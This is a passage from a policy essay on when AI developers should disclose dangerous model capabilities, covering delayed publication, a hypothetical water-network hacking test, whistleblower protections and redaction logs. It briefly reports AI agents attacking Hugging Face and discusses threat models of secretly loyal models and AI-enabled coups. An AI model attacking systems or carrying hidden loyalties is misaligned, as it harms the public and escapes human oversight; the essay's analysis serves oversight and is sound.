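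An independent reviewer has to be able to refuse an extension, which rules out the developer and any intelligence agency with its own use for the capability. The reviewer would need the full test results, technical staff and legal power to order publication. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games where players act as companies and governments, recommends that states form a technical view independent of the companies' lobbying. In those games, secret actions by states often surprised other players near the end. CAISI has the most relevant experience in the United States, but it can't order a company to publish anything, and its reported links to the White House make it a doubtful choice. A small panel appointed by Congress for fixed terms would be more independent, though slower to set up.

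Later publication would let outsiders judge whether the delay was worth it. The developer should report when it made the finding, how strong the capability was, who heard about it and what they did during the delay. It could leave out the elicitation method and any unpatched flaw. To make later edits detectable, it could publish a hash of its confidential findings, as Anthropic did for software flaws. If it did so every month, even when it had found nothing, rivals could not infer from a new hash that something had happened.

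In the water-company case, the developer confirmed the result on day 4, so the ambiguity would expire on day 94. The vendor would have its patch ready on day 40, leaving water companies nearly eight weeks to install it. The developer would then publish the six successes in twenty runs, unless the panel had agreed to wait. If someone showed on day 60 that an open model could carry out the same attack, the developer would have to publish then.

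## The case for public disclosure

On that timetable, the public would learn on day 94 what the developer had confirmed on day 4. There are five main arguments for telling people sooner, and they support disclosing different information. For example, a water company's engineer has to know what to repair, while a voter mostly needs to know what the models can do and who controls them.

### Checking what companies and officials claim

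A company has reasons to exaggerate a capability when selling a model and to downplay it after an accident. Officials may want to avoid a panic or hide their own mistakes. Outsiders have already corrected some claims. For example, software maintainers rated far fewer flaws in their code as serious than Claude had.

A bigger dispute is whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in 2026 that Anthropic's measurements put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend. Independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. Outsiders can't settle the question without Anthropic's test tasks and its results for models it uses only internally.

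Outsiders can check a published claim about an AI model only if it comes with enough evidence, and a percentage in a press release is not enough. A government institute can also do the checking, by testing the model and keeping the result to itself. That addresses a company's incentives to misrepresent the results, but not a government's. When White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, outsiders lost their main way of judging what the American government knew.

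### Defenders, developers and voters

By June, Anthropic had given roughly 200 organisations access to its restricted model. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and private briefings won't reach them all. Their managers can follow general security advice, but one who has to choose between new remote-access controls and a new pump will want to know why the controls can't wait. A public statement can give the reason, that a model took over a similar network in about a third of its attempts, without including the method or the flaw.

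Other developers also learn from published failures. Anthropic searched its old transcripts because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The largest American companies could share many of these lessons privately through the Frontier Model Forum, so publication matters more for developers outside it, such as start-ups, university laboratories and businesses that build agents on other companies' models.

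Public disclosure risks teaching rivals how to build better models as well as safer ones. IFP thinks this risk is manageable for general technical trends, which it believes the leading American and Chinese companies mostly know already. It points out that OpenAI published detailed information about the design and training of GPT-3 in 2020, and that in 2022 Google published "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. This argument is weaker for a new training method, and IFP makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Accounts of accidents are easier to publish, because a developer can usually explain how an agent got out of control without explaining how to train one. The greater obstacle to publishing them is that a candid account can become evidence in court.

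Voters and legislators can't consider a risk they don't know about. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. The poll combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been thinking about the effect of data centres on electricity bills. The same month, members of the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Its findings will depend on what those contacts are willing and allowed to share.

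American surveillance policy shows the limits of briefing Congress in secret instead of informing the public. In 2011 Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two senators on the intelligence committee, warned that the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act in a way that would anger the public. Secrecy rules stopped them from explaining what they meant, so they could not use what they knew to persuade voters. In June 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme two years later. The leak also exposed foreign intelligence operations that the public did not need to know about to judge the phone records programme, which is a good reason to plan in advance what to publish.

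### Secret models and the concentration of power

The fifth argument is that a small group could gain great power from an AI system that nobody else knows it has. AI Frontiers notes that a company has a growing incentive to keep a model to itself if the model speeds up the company's research, because selling access would help competitors. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between internal and public models, leaving one company with great economic power or a large advantage in hacking or persuasion.

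*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper by Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes a company that uses its models to build better ones, so that its lead grows while outsiders see only ordinary product releases. The company could then gain enough power to undermine democratic institutions before they noticed or tried to limit it.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group might use AI to take over a state. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom can refuse, but AI systems doing the same work might not. The main risks it identifies are AI systems that are loyal to one leader, loyalties secretly built into a model, and exclusive access to capabilities such as hacking and weapons design. It recommends more transparency about what models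 can do, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to capabilities among several groups that can check one another.

IFP calls the risk speculative, and there is no public evidence that any developer or official is planning a coup. Publication would give employees, courts, legislators and other companies a chance to object before the lead became too large. It would not be enough to prevent a coup, since reading about a powerful hacking model doesn't give voters a model to defend themselves with. The risk of a coup also weakens the case for sending everything to a secret government office, because that office might be part of the small group.

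The information that matters most here is fairly safe to publish because it would not help an attacker reproduce a capability. It includes which offices have access to the best internal models, what those models are instructed to refuse, and who can override those instructions. A company should name offices and roles rather than individuals, since a spy could use a list of employees' names to choose targets.

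### Three ways to divide the information

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, divides information about advanced models into what companies should publish and what a government body should hold. IFP makes a similar division for information about automated AI research. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on being able to regulate well later. Governments need information early to be able to do so.

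| Proposal | For the public | For the government | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | How a company intends its models to behave, evidence on whether it follows its safety framework, and who has access to the most advanced capabilities | Frontier capabilities and incidents, which CAISI or BIS would pass on | Publication, if companies don't do it voluntarily, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers |
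| IFP | Trends in AI capabilities, how far each company has automated its research, its risk practices and incidents, and how it intends its models to behave | Some particularly sensitive information | Disclosure of risk management and intended behaviour, incident reports, and whistleblower protection |
| Winter and Bullock | Information that companies can release without competitive harm | Detailed test results and security measures | Both publication and confidential reports, with independent audits later |

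CSET is one of the few sources to discuss strategic ambiguity by name. It suggests that the US government may want to keep frontier capabilities unclear, at least temporarily, while policymakers work out a response. It doesn't specify how long the ambiguity should last. It also makes a strong case for publishing even fairly sensitive information, since civil society could then respond too and excessive secrecy could make other countries suspicious.

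CSET's two categories also overlap. A safety framework typically requires stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. If a company keeps the model's capability level secret, outside experts can't tell whether it should have added those safeguards, so the company would have to publish at least whether the model had crossed the threshold.

IFP asks for unusually specific figures, such as how often staff review work done by AI, how much computing power goes to experiments AI designed, and how far internal models outperform public ones. These would be some of the best early signs that a company was getting far ahead of everyone else. But IFP wants most of these disclosures to stay voluntary, and the company with the most alarming figures would have the most reason not to publish them. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would go further. As introduced, it would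 require companies to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version Trahan is now working on would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues.

Winter and Bullock think publication and confidential reporting complement each other. Universities, charities and independent researchers can study published documents, which lets a small agency concentrate on confidential reports containing details that would endanger the public or reveal trade secrets if published. Winter and Bullock think states can run the publication rules reasonably well but usually lack the capacity to handle confidential reports. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.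 Their estimate leaves out the cost of preparing the reports, but companies already run most of the tests.

Winter and Bullock's argument depends on a government office that can keep secrets and act on what it learns. They wrote in April 2026, before CAISI stopped publishing and lost another director. With a weaker office, it makes sense to publish more, because outsiders may have to do some of the work Winter and Bullock expected the government to do.

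### What companies have promised to share

The value of voluntary publication depends on the commitments companies make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%, where 100% meant that a company had fully committed to a practice.

Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less on sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 90% because they specified what they would share and with whom. Google DeepMind got 50% because it listed the kinds of information it would share but described the recipients only in phrases such as "appropriate government authorities". OpenAI got 10%. Its policy mentioned working with government and industry but did not specify what it would tell them.

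Some promises also got weaker. In February 2025, xAI's policy committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August xAI had changed this to "may notify". None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference.

These scores measure promises, not behaviour. OpenAI scored 10%, yet it later published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack and notified more than 100 organisations about what its agents had done. But a company that has promised nothing can stop making such disclosures whenever they become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a log of changes to their policies with the reasons for each, as Anthropic in effect did when it explained why it was dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally. A log would not stop a company from weakening a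 promise, but it would make the change easier to notice.

### Whistleblowers

If a company breaks its promises and the government does nothing, the public may have to rely on an employee to speak up. Employees who do so can lose a great deal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because many of the risks they worried about were not illegal.

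That is still largely true. The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies, and federal protections generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. The main law that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government employees. Winter and Bullock note that it would probably have been legal to release a model as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone without warning. An employee who told the government about such a plan would therefore have had no violation to report.

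The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who tell the government about what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Companies could not use arbitration clauses to keep disputes out of court. According to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, severance and non-disclosure agreements currently discourage employees from reporting concerns even to Congress.

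Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before January, he will have to reintroduce it. In June, he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Act offers no reward for reporting. CSET suggests that payments may be appropriate, since a whistleblower may never work in the industry again. But payments could attract weak claims, so an agency would have to check each report before paying.

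State protections for whistleblowers vary. California protects employees who report violations of any law, as Winter and Bullock note. SB 53 adds protection for risk-management staff, but this would not help an engineer who came across a catastrophic danger by chance. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group this protection covers. New York goes further and protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. Since August 2026 the European Union has protected people who report violations of its AI Act, but generally not those who report a danger that breaks no EU law.

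The federal proposals might give more protection to the tester in the water-company case, who works for an outside firm. Sayidali and colleagues say the defence-bill amendment covers contractors as well as employees, and The Legal 500 describes Grassley's original bill as covering independent contractors too. Whether either would protect an employee of a contracted firm depends on the exact wording.

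Even the broadest of these measures mainly covers disclosures to an employer or the government. If the tester told CAISSI and got no answer, going to a newspaper would still be risky. The 2024 letter asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish their concerns after other routes have failed. A law could adopt this rule, but it would have to define failure, for instance as 30 days without a substantive reply. It could also protect only disclosures that leave out elicitation methods and unpatched flaws, so that the public gets the warning without the most dangerous details.

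### Publishing too much or too soon

A company can publish a method later if it withholds it now, but it can't take the method back once it's public. Details that look harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. One report might name the software that let a model plan its attack, another the kind of network it attacked, and a third the cost per run. A skilled attacker, perhaps with help from an AI model, could combine them into a method that none of the reports describes. This is a good reason to review a company's publications together instead of one at a time.

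Withholding a warning can also do irreversible harm. If attackers shut down a town's water supply before its operator is warned, a later warning doesn't undo the damage. The danger of publishing an attack method therefore doesn't justify hiding the fact that an attack is possible.

Early reports may also be wrong, as Anthropic's first estimate of serious open-source flaws was. A false alarm wastes defenders' time and makes them less likely to act on the next one.

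A software case from 2022 suggests that a premature warning can do little harm if it is careful. On 25 October the OpenSSL project, whose encryption software runs on a large share of the world's servers, announced that it would release a fix for a critical flaw a week later. It gave no technical details. Many companies spent the week finding out which of their systems used the affected version. On 1 November the project released the patch and lowered the rating from critical to high, after further analysis showed that the flaw was harder to exploit than it had seemed. Some of the companies' extra work was unnecessary, but they knew what to patch, and the announcement had given attackers little useful information.

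AI developers could copy this approach. In the water-company case, the developer could state in its first notice that the result came from twenty runs in one simulated network and that no outsider had repeated it. If CAISSI then succeeded only once in twenty attempts, the developer could publish a dated correction. Keeping the result secret until everyone was certain would reduce embarrassment, but fewer people could find the mistake.

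### Delay, totals and redaction

Delayed publication works best when the danger has a clear end, such as the day customers finish installing a patch. Historians, researchers and other developers can still learn from a three-month-old report, but it is much less useful to a small water company, which needs the warning during the delay. Delay can also keep information from voters until after an election. If a company had confirmed a finding in early September 2026 and waited 90 days to publish it, the public would have learned about it a month after the midterms. Publishing a short general warning immediately and the details later would avoid most of this problem.

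Aggregate statistics can show what a secret programme is doing without describing any one case. Since 2014 the US government has let technology companies publish how many national security demands they receive, but only in bands such as 0 to 249. There are so few frontier models that bands that wide would be useless for them, and exact figures can reveal too much. For example, if CAISSI reported that three models had crossed its threshold by March and four by June, and only one company had released a new model in between, everyone would know which model was the fourth.

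Yearly totals would make this kind of inference harder. They should include the number of models tested as well as the number that crossed the threshold, because four out of five is a different result from four out of 40. They should also show how many findings the agency was still withholding and how long it had withheld them. These totals would help Congress notice if secrecy was growing, but a water company would still not know what to fix, and a researcher could not check a test.

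Redacting a document keeps more useful information public than withholding all of it. SB 53 already requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. Similarly, in American freedom-of-information lawsuits, the agency usually has to give the court a list of what it withheld and why, and the judge can read the originals in private.

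The developer in the water-company case might publish the tester's report on day 41, the day after the vendor releases its patch. A log of the redactions could look like this:

| Part of the report | What readers see | Recorded reason | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Six successes in twenty runs | None needed | None |
| Instructions and tools | "Four pages removed" | The method may work on weaker models | Every six months |
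| Software flaw | "Two pages removed" | Customers are still installing the patch | Day 71 |
| Discussion of the test | "One paragraph removed" | Commercially sensitive | None |

The first three entries are reasonable. A reviewer with access to the full report might find that the missing paragraph in the fourth describes a manager's attempt to stop the test early. Publishing it would be embarrassing but would not help an attacker or a competitor. The reviewer could ask the developer to restore the paragraph and, if the developer refused, say publicly that the reason for omitting it was inadequate.

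This works only if the reviewer can see everything and speak freely. xAI's August 2025 policy says the company "may" show unredacted documents to vetted outside testers or government agencies, which leaves the decision to xAI. A reviewer who relies on the company for future work may also be reluctant to challenge it, so a regulator or court should choose the reviewer, even if the company pays. Even then, the reviewer can only compare the published report with the original. If the manager had kept the paragraph out of the original, the log would have no entry for it, and the reviewer would learn about it only if the tester or a colleague reported it.
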